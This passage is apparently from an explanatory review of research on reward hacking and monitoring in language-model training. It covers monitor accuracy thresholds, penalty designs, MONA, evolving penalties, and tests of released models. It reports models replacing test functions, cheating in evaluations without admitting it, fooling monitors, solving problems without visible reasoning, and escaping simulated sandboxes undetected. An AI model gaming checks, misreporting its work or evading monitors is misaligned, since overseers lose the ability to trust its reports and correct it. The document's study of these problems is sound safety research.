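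Khalifa and colleagues tried several ways to prevent this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They penalized detected hacks, or added a lenient or strict prohibition to the prompt. They also tried inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt tells the model to use the loophole and the developer removes that instruction afterwards. Finally, they deleted every hacked example from the imitation data and repeated the reinforcement learning with the loophole still open.

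| Intervention | Hacking | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | Below 0.04 |
| Penalty for detected hacks | Below 20% | Recovers and keeps improving |
| Lenient prohibition in the prompt | Below 20% | About 0.40 |
| Strict prohibition in the prompt | Below 20% | Falls to zero |
| Inoculation prompting | Below 20% | Falls early, then partly recovers |
| Filtered imitation data | Near zero throughout | About 0.78 |

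The strict prohibition, which warned that any trick would invalidate the solution, left a model that solved nothing. The model also rarely hacked, so it was passing few tests by any means. A developer who looked only at hacking rates would have missed this and preferred the prohibitions to the penalties, because they reduced hacking faster. Honesty doesn't by itself explain the failure, because the same model solved most puzzles honestly after training on the filtered data. Training may have become stuck once every attempt failed, but it is unclear what started the collapse.

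The penalties deliberately removed only part of the reward for a detected hack. An honest solution earned 1, a failure earned 0, and a detected hack earned 1 − p, with p set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. A model that always attempts an honest solution earns more than one that always hacks if it solves over a quarter of the puzzles at the largest penalty, or over three quarters at the smallest. Larger penalties suppressed hacking better, but a model that can detect when it is stuck would still earn more by hacking as a last resort, without lowering its true reward.

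Filtering gave the best result, but it would not have protected two models that learned to hack without seeing any examples of hacking. To filter the data, a developer has to check each example once against the true task, while a penalty requires a check on every attempt during training. In Countdown-Code, that check only has to compare the files before and after the attempt, because every hack changes something the model should have left alone.

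The penalties also reduced hacking outside the puzzles, on a set of short programming problems called HumanEval. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that exploited those tests rose from 3% to 38% after training on Countdown-Code. With increasing penalties during that training, it rose only to 15%.

### How accurate a monitor has to be

Most monitors are less reliable than a file comparison. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (November 2026) studied how a monitor's mistakes affect training. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, in three environments, with ten random seeds per condition. The model answered without a chain of thought, so the monitors judged only the answers or the model's internal activity.

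The main environment used medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode, a practice site. The model could solve a problem or replace the function that ran the tests. It earned 3.0 for passing and 0.5 for code that compiled, and lost 3.0 if the monitor flagged its answer. One monitor was a much larger language model, Qwen3 235B, used as a judge. Another was a probe, a small classifier applied to the trained model's internal activity and trained on examples of deception in unrelated tasks.

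With these simple penalties, the models still hacked in most runs, and they ended up far worse at programming than models trained without the loophole. Models trained with the judge performed slightly better than the untrained model, and those trained with the probe performed slightly worse.

The expected rewards help explain why. Suppose the monitor is right with probability a, whether an answer is a hack or not, and an honest attempt succeeds with probability s. A hack that compiles always collects 3.5 and loses 3.0 when the monitor catches it. An honest attempt collects 0.5, earns another 3.0 if it succeeds, and loses 3.0 when the monitor flags it by mistake. The expected rewards are

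hacking: 3.5 − 3a

honest work: 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − a).

Honest work earns more when

a > 1 − s/2.

The model was solving about 35% of problems when hacking usually took over. At that rate, with a monitor that is right 90% of the time, the expected reward is 3.5 − 2.7 = 0.8 for hacking and 0.5 + 1.05 − 0.3 = 1.25 for honest work, the figures Wong and colleagues report.

| Solve rate (s) | Honest reward with a 90%-accurate monitor | Hacking reward with the same monitor | Accuracy at which the two are equal |
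|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 95% |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 90% |
| 35% | 1.25 | 0.80 | 82.5% |
| 50% | 1.70 | 0.80 | 75% |
| 80% | 2.60 | 0.80 | 60% |

Harder tasks need better monitors because difficulty lowers the reward for honest work but not the reward for hacking. Any monitor better than chance removes the advantage of hacking if the model can always solve the problem, but only a perfect one does if the model never can. This is a problem for developers because hard tasks are often also the ones where hacks are hardest to detect.

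At the start, the model solved only about 20% of the standard problems, a rate at which a 90%-accurate monitor merely breaks even. The same researchers had tested such a monitor in *Steering RL Training* (2025), a smaller study with three seeds and a similar environment. They simulated the monitor by randomly flipping 10% of perfect labels. In one of the three runs, the model still learned to hack after the monitor missed a few hacks, which earned unusually high rewards.

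Real monitors don't make both kinds of mistake equally often. If a monitor catches a share c of hacks and wrongly flags a share f of honest attempts, the condition becomes

c − f > 1 − s.

Before training, the Qwen3 235B judge caught 67.3% of hacks and wrongly flagged 3.5% of other answers. With that difference of about 64 percentage points, honest work would earn more reward than hacking only if the model solved over 36% of the problems. The probe caught 51% of hacks and wrongly flagged 9.6% of other answers, which raises the required solve rate to almost 59%. The model initially solved only 20%, so by this calculation neither monitor was accurate enough to make honest work earn more than hacking, even if the monitors had stayed as accurate throughout training.

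A larger penalty would seem to be an easy remedy. With a penalty of k, honest work earns more than hacking when

a > 1/2 + 3(1 − s)/(2k),

so doubling the penalty to 6 lowers the required accuracy at a 35% solve rate from 82.5% to about 66%. But a large penalty also makes honest mistakes by the monitor more expensive. A useless program that compiles and never alarms the monitor earns 0.5. Honest work beats it only if 3s is greater than k(1 − a). With a 90%-accurate monitor, the model must solve more than 10% of problems when the penalty is 3, and more than 20% when it is 6.

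Some runs did collapse in this way. When Wong and colleagues doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's score, the model ended up producing only incorrect answers in 40% of the runs. Across the whole study, only 12 of the 670 runs collapsed. When they halved the penalty, the model hacked despite the occasional penalty.

### Why a monitor's accuracy before training can mislead

The calculation treats the monitor's accuracy as fixed, but training can change it. A model may learn to satisfy a monitor while still using the shortcut, much as some policies learned to exploit process reward models. In three of the judge-monitored runs, the judge's accuracy dropped by 43% during training. On the same answers, the accuracy of three other judges not used in training dropped by 30% to 34%, so a developer could not have relied on a fresh judge to discover the problem.

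Wong and colleagues separated this effect from ordinary inaccuracy by simulating monitors with random errors, which leave the model no pattern to exploit. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed hacking and preserved performance at least as well as real monitors of the same or higher initial accuracy.

Before training, Qwen3 235B and a more capable model, GLM 5.1, spotted hacks with almost equal accuracy (85.7% and 85.2%) and similarly few false alarms. Yet the models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. GLM 5.1 also lost less accuracy during training. Letting the judges reason before their verdict was not a reliable substitute for a better judge, because it raised Qwen3 235B's accuracy at the end of training but lowered GLM 5.1's.

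At the other extreme, *Steering RL Training* tested a monitor with perfect labels. Models trained without a monitor hacked 79% of the time. Penalizing the answers this monitor flagged reduced the rate to about zero, and the models solved more problems than models trained in an environment with no loophole. The researchers could not explain this improvement, but the penalty may also have discouraged similar bad habits that go unnoticed when there is no obvious loophole. Performance fell with less accurate monitors, probably because training also discouraged innocent features of the wrongly flagged answers.

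Instead of penalizing flagged answers, a developer can exclude them from the training update, which *Steering RL Training* calls screening. Screening hurt performance slightly less than penalties did at the same accuracy, but it gives the model no reason to avoid hacking. In the later study, hacking emerged in four of ten runs even when perfect labels determined which answers to exclude. The labels counted an answer as a hack only if its solution was also wrong, so answers that replaced the test but had a correct solution stayed in the training data, and the model replaced the test more often.

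### Easier problems

Wong and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the training problems while keeping the test problems fixed. Every unmonitored run hacked on the standard problems, of which the model initially solved about 20%. Only 60% of runs hacked on an easier set, of which it initially solved 49%, and the hacking appeared about 70 steps later on average. Among runs that hacked, those on the easier problems also ended with performance about 4 points higher. Extending the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps barely changed the results, so the easier problems had not merely delayed the hacking.

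A plausible explanation for this difference is how strongly training reinforces a hack when one first appears. With 16 answers sampled per problem, GRPO gives a hack a weight of about 3.9 if it is the only answer that passes. If seven honest answers also pass, the hack and the honest answers each get a weight of 1.0. A rare hack therefore has much more influence on problems that the model can't yet solve. Expected rewards cannot explain the difference, because without a monitor, hacking earns 3.5 at every level of difficulty, and honest work earns less unless the model solves everything.

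This also implies that a developer can reduce hacking without detecting any of it, by starting with problems the model has a fair chance of solving. But developers also want to train on hard problems, because models have more to learn from them.

### Results in medical chat and biography writing

The researchers then tested whether these lessons would improve monitors in two other environments. They lowered the threshold for flagging an answer, replaced some of the hardest training examples with easier ones, and used a more capable judge. They excluded answers that probes flagged instead of penalizing them.

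In the medical environment, a patient asks the model a question and adds a leading question that suggests a diagnosis, which is right half the time. The model earns a reward of 1.0 for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient who is wrong, so always agreeing with the patient earns 0.75 on average. Wong and colleagues call this flattery a poor strategy because a right answer always earns more, but it is a good strategy for their model, which initially answered only about 25% of the standard training questions correctly.

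A simple probe penalty did not reduce flattery. The improved probe method cut it by 22.4 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, and performance on questions without a suggestion fell by only 1.2 points. The improved judge cut flattery by 23.2 points with no loss of performance. Both improved methods brought flattery down to about the level of a model trained without the loophole.

In the biography environment, the model writes a paragraph about a famous person. It earns reward for the number of facts, the share of them that a judge can confirm from Wikipedia, and the quality of the writing. The number of facts counts double, and this loophole leads the model to invent facts. All three scores in the table run from 0 to 1.

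| Training | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| No loophole | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Loophole, no monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Loophole, simple judge | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Loophole, improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Loophole, improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

The improved judge eliminated almost all of the invention, reducing it by 86.2 percentage points. Whether it raised performance depends on the measure. Wong and colleagues define performance here as the equally weighted sum of the three scores, minus a small penalty for overly simple prose, and by that definition it fell from 1.46 to 1.25. But a reader who wants accurate biographies would surely prefer the monitored model, whose share of confirmed facts was almost three times as high. The model trained without the loophole had a much higher share still, so fixing the reward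 would have been better than monitoring its exploitation.

The researchers conclude that "no intervention method fully mitigated reward hacking without impacting performance". The medical judge comes closest to an exception. All the experiments used one small model, and the researchers knew each loophole in advance, so they could measure the hacking exactly.

### Penalties that change during training

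In open-ended tasks, nobody can list every shortcut beforehand. Developers often train models for such tasks with a preference reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) use a language model to look for new shortcuts during training.

In Dynalize, a large model reads 32 recent responses and their reward-model scores every five training steps. It looks for undesirable habits that training is reinforcing, and can write one new penalty at a time. A smaller judge then checks every response against the current list of penalties. The policy loses 0.5 points for each habit the judge finds. The system drops a penalty once no sampled response triggers it.

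The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model as a counselor and as a short-story writer. They measured quality with MindEval for counseling and EQ-Bench for writing, two benchmarks that played no part in the reward. The final scores are averages over the last quarter of training.

| Task and reward | Reward-model score at the end | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
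| Counseling, reward model only | 1.00 | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counseling, with evolving penalties | 0.92 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Writing, reward model only | 12.19 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Writing, with evolving penalties | 10.93 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

In both tasks, the penalties lowered the measured reward and raised the benchmark score. Without them, the benchmark score rose and then fell while the reward-model score kept rising. A developer could avoid that decline by stopping early, so it is fairer to compare against the unpenalized run's best score. At the end of training, the penalized models still beat that score by 0.15 points in counseling and 1.9 in writing, so the penalties did more than prevent the late decline.

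Many of the habits were harmless in a single response. By the end of unpenalized training, about 60% of the counselor's replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic" regardless of the prompt. The reward model scored each response separately, so it could not detect repetition across them. The largest benchmark gain in counseling was on a scale for natural, unformulaic communication, where the penalized model scored 3.66 and the unpenalized model scored 2.52. This is partly expected, since the penalties targeted formulaic habits. Gains on the other four scales ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 points.

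The benchmarks depend on language models as judges. GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and judged the main counseling results, so its scores might have been biased toward its own preferences. But the penalized model's lead was almost identical with another judge, Kimi-K3, which gave it 4.05 at the end and the unpenalized model 3.59.

Baldo and colleagues tested two alternatives that might have made the penalties unnecessary. They trained the counselor on conversations of up to four replies, so that any repetition would appear in the reward model's input, but the benchmark score still rose and then fell. They also retrained the reward model with about 15,000 new pairs of responses illustrating the habits they had found, added to the original 30,000 or so. Its accuracy on test pairs hardly changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, and the policy mostly exploited new habits. In both cases, adding evolving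 penalties gave higher benchmark scores. The penalties require a judge to evaluate every training response and the larger model to run occasionally.

### Constraints that do not rely on catching hacks

Inoculation prompting instructs the model to hack during training instead of penalizing it for hacking, so the model can learn to hack when instructed rather than as a general habit. In Countdown-Code, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked almost all the time with the instruction and almost never after the researchers removed it. In *Steering RL Training*, the protection was partial and varied greatly between runs, and some models learned the hack almost completely. The prompt that protected best also reduced programming performance most.

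That trade-off makes sense, because a model that mostly hacks during training gets little practice at the task. The more reliably a prompt elicits the hack, the fewer legitimate solutions there are to reinforce. Inoculation prompting might therefore be better suited to cases where some hacking is unavoidable than to cases where the developer could penalize it accurately.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* constrains how the model processes the task. A language model assigns probabilities to the words of its prompt as well as its response. The method penalizes departures from the original model's probabilities for the prompt, but not for the response. In three tasks where ordinary training led to hacking rates of up to 100%, the method kept the rates below 3%, and true accuracy was as good or better. The method needs no detector, so the break-even accuracy of a monitor does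 not apply to it.

Another approach, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (*MONA*; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), aims to prevent a model from learning to prepare a hack several steps ahead. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action based on its immediate reward and all the rewards that follow. MONA replaces those later rewards with an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be. The model can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer in advance.

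In one MONA experiment, a model writes tests for a programming problem and then a program that passes them. The model earns reward for correct tests, but nothing measures whether they cover the whole problem. Suppose trivial and thorough tests both earn 0.9, and the program earns 0.95 on the trivial tests but 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, giving 1.85 for trivial tests and 1.5 for thorough ones, so the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA counts only the first reward when training the model to write tests. That reward is 0.9 either way, so the model has no reason to prefer trivial tests.

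Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash models both with and without MONA, using the same rewards and ten seeds for each. The MONA models earned less measured reward but did better on high-quality tests that the models had not written. The ordinarily trained models had learned to write simple tests and poor programs.

In their second experiment, the effect on performance depends on the evaluation. A model must summarize a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalizes any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow points to the "correct" decision 70% of the time and nationality always does. The ordinarily trained model almost never triggered the monitor but still used nationality, and it scored higher than it could have without it. The MONA model scored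 about as well as possible without using nationality.

This closely resembles the hint model, with nationality as a hint that is always right in training. If the same bias persists when the model is used, ignoring nationality lowers accuracy on the biased labels by up to 30 points. When the researchers changed the applicants' nationalities but not the correct decisions, the ordinary model's performance dropped sharply and the MONA model's did not. The penalty for mentioning nationality seems to have made little difference. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, and the ordinary model behaved much the same.

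The overseer's approval has to come from judgment, not observed results. When the researchers replaced it with the outcomes that a separate, frozen model achieved from the same summaries, the loan model went back to using nationality. But the approval does not have to be perfect. In a third experiment, a simulated agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, but could earn more reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two. An agent trained to optimize only the next step did the job as intended when the approval was accurate. When the approval was noisier, the agent had to optimize over more steps to succeed, but with too many steps it learned to block the camera.

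MONA does not help with hacks that take a single step. A model that replaces a test function in the same response as its solution, as in Wong and colleagues' main environment, gets the reward immediately. MONA can also prevent a model from learning good strategies that no overseer would recognize. Farquhar and colleagues gave the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, which experts first took for a mistake. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and advised developers to improve their monitoring first. They thought the lost performance might be worth accepting for future systems that are strongly superhuman, because people would be unable to tell a brilliant strategy from a harmful one.

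## Reports on large-scale training and measurements of released models

Companies train their main models with far more computation than most of the controlled experiments used, and constraints may have different effects at that scale. The published evidence is also harder to interpret, because companies rarely train a second copy of an expensive model without the constraint, and they choose which internal comparisons to publish. Successive releases differ in data, architecture and training methods, so a change in performance between them could have many causes. Outside testers can still measure how often released models cheat and how much those models can do without writing down their reasoning.

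### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a preliminary model, R1-Zero, which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained with very few constraints. The model earned reward for right answers and for putting its reasoning and answer between the required tags. The researchers placed no demands on the content of the reasoning because they suspected that human patterns of thought would limit what the model could discover. Over 10,400 training steps, with 512 attempts per step, accuracy on the AIME 2024 problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

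For R1 itself, the researchers added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. They ran ablation experiments, which compare training with and without one component, and found that this reward slightly reduced performance. They kept it because people prefer readable text.

The small size of the loss fits the pattern in the legibility experiments, where the worst losses came from rewards that could rank a wrong attempt above a right one. The language reward can't exceed 1. If a right answer earns 1 point, a right answer written entirely in the wrong language would at worst tie with a wrong answer written entirely in the right language.

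The language reward can still dominate the update on some problems. Suppose all 16 attempts at a problem fail, but half are entirely in English and the other half are 90% English. GRPO gives the two halves weights of +1 and −1, the same weights it would give right and wrong answers in an evenly divided group. Some of the drop in performance may come from updates like this, which teach the model nothing about solving the problem. Alternatively, mixing languages may have helped the model reason.

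DeepSeek also made R1 more readable by filtering its training examples. The researchers sampled several solutions to each problem from a partly trained model and kept only those with correct answers. They removed solutions whose reasoning mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks, which left about 600,000 examples for the next stage of training. Like PAPO, this method compares reasoning quality only among correct answers, but DeepSeek's overall results don't isolate its effect on accuracy.

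### Why DeepSeek avoided learned reward models

DeepSeek did not use process reward models for R1's reasoning tasks. It had found that neural reward models were prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and retraining them would have taken a lot of computation and complicated the training process. These objections apply equally to outcome reward models, which DeepSeek also rejected. Instead, it used programs that compared mathematical answers with a key and ran code against tests. DeepSeek's decision is therefore evidence against using neural reward models in long training runs, but only weak evidence about whether reliable feedback on steps would help.

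DeepSeek used learned reward models for general tasks such as writing, where a program cannot check the answer, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning. Longer use of the preference reward could lead to reward hacking. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The harmlessness model scored the reasoning as well, so training put some direct pressure on R1's chain of thought to look safe.

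DeepSeek later did train on a learned verifier's scores for the proofs in DeepSeekMath-V2, so its position seems to depend on the task and on how well it can protect the verifier.

### When the score depends on how testers count cheating

Outside testers can score the same attempts under different rules, though they usually can't retrain a model to avoid shortcuts. METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI systems, did this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives models software tasks and estimates each model's 50% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

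METR normally counts an attempt that breaks the rules or exploits a loophole as a failure, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. R&D World gives the results under that rule and two alternatives.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours |

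The confidence interval for the middle estimate runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, because discarding the attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks. The highest estimate is far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement of what Sol can do.

None of these rules gives the score that Sol would have achieved if it had not cheated. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks, solves four honestly, fails two honestly and cheats on four. Its score is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success and 67% if the tester discards the four attempts where it cheated. If the model had worked honestly on those four tasks, it might have solved anywhere from none to all of them, so its honest score could be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

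The choice of rule can also determine whether a constraint appears to help. Suppose a developer stops this model from cheating without changing anything else, and it then solves two of those four tasks honestly. Its score is now 60%, which is 20 points higher than before if the tester had counted cheating as failure, and 20 points lower if the tester had counted it as success. A published capability score is therefore hard to use as a baseline unless the tester explains how they treated cheating.

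OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's raw chain of thought, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. The approval requirement gave the company some control over what became public, though the published findings are unflattering.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* focuses on cybersecurity tasks, in which a model has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters. The models are supposed to hack only within stated limits, but some searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the task or probed the evaluation software for the answer. A language model reviewed the records for such behavior and may have missed some cases, so the reported rates are probably too low.

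Every model in the analysis tried to cheat at least sometimes, and more capable models did not consistently try more or less often. AISI takes this as a sign that training methods, including alignment training, substantially influence cheating. The result also suggests that a developer can make a model more capable without making it cheat more, but the models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show how reducing cheating in any one of them would affect its task performance.

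AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, to check that cheating has not inflated them. This slows its work, but asking the models whether they cheated is not a good substitute. They did not consistently report cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Many also cheated without mentioning it in their chain of thought.

### BAITBENCH and a rule against shortcuts

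*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measured cheating by scoring the same submissions with and without a shortcut. The researchers asked seven AI agents to build models that predict a value from a table of data. The agents could test their predictions repeatedly on a public test set. The researchers then scored the final submissions on a held-out set that lacked the shortcut.

In one task, the rows come from entities that can be thought of as customers. Each customer's value depends partly on 50 measured features and partly on a personal offset that isn't captured by the features. The same customers appear in the training data and the public test set, so an agent can average a customer's known values. This works very well until the agent is tested on the held-out set, which contains new customers. In another task, the public test set contains near-copies of training rows with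 identical target values. In the last task, the labels are coin flips, so there is no pattern to find, and an honest agent should report that it can do no better than 50%.

Two language models judged whether each submission relied on a shortcut and concluded that it did in 57.1% of their verdicts. The rate was 82.5% on the task with repeated customers, 72.5% on the one with near-copies and 16.3% on the one with random labels. In the two tasks with a real pattern, every submission that the judges labeled as reward hacking did worse on the held-out set. The median increase in error was 1.005 for those submissions and 0.012 for the others. This difference shows how much the shortcuts inflated the public results, but it does not independently confirm the verdicts, because the judges had seen the held-out scores.

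Half the runs included a process constraint in the prompt, a rule warning against leaked data, duplicates and similar shortcuts.

| Agent | Reward hacking without the rule | Reward hacking with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
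| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All agents | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The rule lowered the average by only 6.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 3.0 to 9.5. Most of the drop came from GPT-5.4, and four of the agents showed no significant change. Prasad and colleagues also asked agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it, but this made little difference: the rate was 55.6% without the request and 56.3% with it. Ignorance doesn't seem to be the main problem, because in runs that both judges had labeled as reward hacking, another judge found that six of the seven agents usually recognized the shortcut or questioned their own method.

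Kimi K2.5 logged no experiments in 99 of its 178 judged runs, and its rate in the remaining runs was 46.8%. Its low overall rate therefore does not mean it was the most honest agent, because a model that gets little done has few chances to cheat. The same applies to the strict prohibition in Countdown-Code.

Agents also cheated less when they had more data. The rate fell from 70.7% with 100 rows to 47.9% with 100,000, although the task with repeated customers did not follow this trend. Prasad and colleagues suggest that more data makes the honest pattern easier to learn. Similarly, the model that Wong and colleagues trained hacked less often on easier problems.

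Some of these shortcuts would be reasonable methods in other circumstances. A shop predicting what its existing customers will spend should use their past spending, and a rule against doing so would make its predictions worse. Using past spending would be a mistake only if the shop needed predictions for new customers. In the hint model's terms, the held-out set determines the shortcut's reliability in use, but real users' data may be more like the public set. The 57.1% figure also combines runs in which the agents were warned about such shortcuts with runs in which they were only told to improve the public score.

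### The monitorability tax

Other measurements of large models concern how easily a monitor can tell what a model is doing, and what developers give up to keep this possible. OpenAI's policy is not to grade the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, because it expects that enough pressure on the text would make it less informative. But it disclosed that it had accidentally graded the chain of thought in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

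OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behavior, such as whether it cheated or used a hint. OpenAI tested this in 24 environments. In some, researchers changed the prompt and checked whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning why the model's answer had changed. In others, the monitor had to determine which theorem the model used, or whether its code exploited the grading.

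OpenAI scores monitors with g-mean², which is the share of relevant cases a monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest attempts scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

Models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. To see how model size affected this, OpenAI trained models whose pretraining compute (the computation used for initial training on text) varied by a factor of about 100. It then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and programming tasks. It tested each model at several levels of reasoning effort to compare models of different sizes at the same average score on three capability tests.

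They found that a smaller model that reasoned for longer could often match a larger one that reasoned briefly. The smaller model was easier to monitor but used more computation to answer. The invented figures below show how a developer might weigh the options.

| Option (invented figures) | Compute per problem | Problems solved | Monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, brief reasoning | 20 | 70% | 0.50 |
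| Small model, long reasoning | 40 | 70% | 0.80 |
| Large model, longer reasoning | 40 | 73% | 0.60 |

A developer that switches from the first option to the second solves the same number of problems but uses twice as much compute. If it would have used 40 units of compute anyway, the second option solves 3 points fewer than the third. OpenAI uses "monitorability tax" for both the extra compute and the slightly lower capability at equal compute. In OpenAI's experiments, the capability loss was small and the gain in monitorability was much larger.

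This is better evidence than a comparison of commercial releases, because OpenAI trained the models as a series and gave them the same reinforcement learning tasks. But it trained each size only once, and the medium-sized model noticeably departed from the pattern of the others. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks. OpenAI did not count how long users would wait for the longer reasoning, which could matter more to some developers than the computing cost.

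A developer can also add monitoring only when it is needed. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had used a hint, and let the monitor read the reasoning behind their replies. This improved monitorability, especially for models that had reasoned briefly. Showing the monitor only the replies helped less, since the models' reasoning revealed more than their replies did.

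### Models that need less visible reasoning

The 2025 results were fairly encouraging. Monitorability rose early in two of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs and did not fall much afterwards. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* gave another reason for confidence by reporting that models had little ability to control what their reasoning revealed.

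By the end of 2026 the evidence was less reassuring. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. One of these is a model's need to write down its reasoning to solve a hard problem. Their paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, is the technical report behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

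AISI tested models on mathematics problems that they had to answer without written working. According to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks and estimated that the model's 50% time horizon without visible reasoning was probably 15 to 40 minutes. That estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the set. The same researchers had expected models to reach 30 minutes only at the end of the decade.

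AISI also found that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The test does not show how often models leave content out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

These changes matter because monitors are less effective when they see only a model's actions. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (restricted computing environments) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI tested a pre-release version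 of Mythos with its safeguards turned off.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, its published document on the model's abilities and risks, also describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, as quoted by The Stack. Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most output lengths, so the drop isn't only a result of Astra writing less.

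In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues found that models could do more without visible reasoning when their base models, the versions that have had only pretraining, had lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text. A perplexity of 10 is like choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Some changes in architecture also let models do more without visible reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning.

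Astra's decline may have several of these causes. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity are consistently better at working without visible reasoning. The post also mentions reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so does more computation before writing each token. Outsiders can't tell how much of the decline came from Astra's design and how much from better pretraining.

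### What it costs to require visible reasoning

Requiring a model to write out its steps adds no computation on problems it can solve only that way. Once the model can solve a problem without writing out its steps, the requirement makes its output longer than necessary. If the written reasoning takes 4,000 tokens and the answer alone takes 40, for example, the output is about 100 times as long. As models get better at solving problems without written steps, developers could save computation on more problems by dropping the requirement.

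Requiring visible reasoning need not lower accuracy and can raise it on harder problems. A 50% time horizon of 30 minutes means the model fails about half the problems of that length when it can't write anything down, so a developer has good reason to let it write. The pressure to drop visible reasoning should therefore be strongest for routine tasks, where writing it out uses more compute but adds few correct answers.

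Requiring a model to write something also doesn't guarantee that the text is useful to a monitor. A model that has already worked out the answer internally can add a plausible derivation afterwards, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it described carrying the one. To ensure that the written steps are necessary, a developer might have to use a less capable model or give up a better architecture. That would be a much larger sacrifice than generating extra tokens, because lower perplexity is a central aim of pretraining and improves models in many other ways.

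The monitorability tax could grow for the same reason. A developer can now choose a smaller model that reasons at length. But as larger models improve, the smaller one will need more computation to match them, and may eventually be unable to. The smaller model could also become able to solve more problems without writing out its reasoning, which would make its longer reasoning less informative. OpenAI's 2025 experiments do not cover either possibility.

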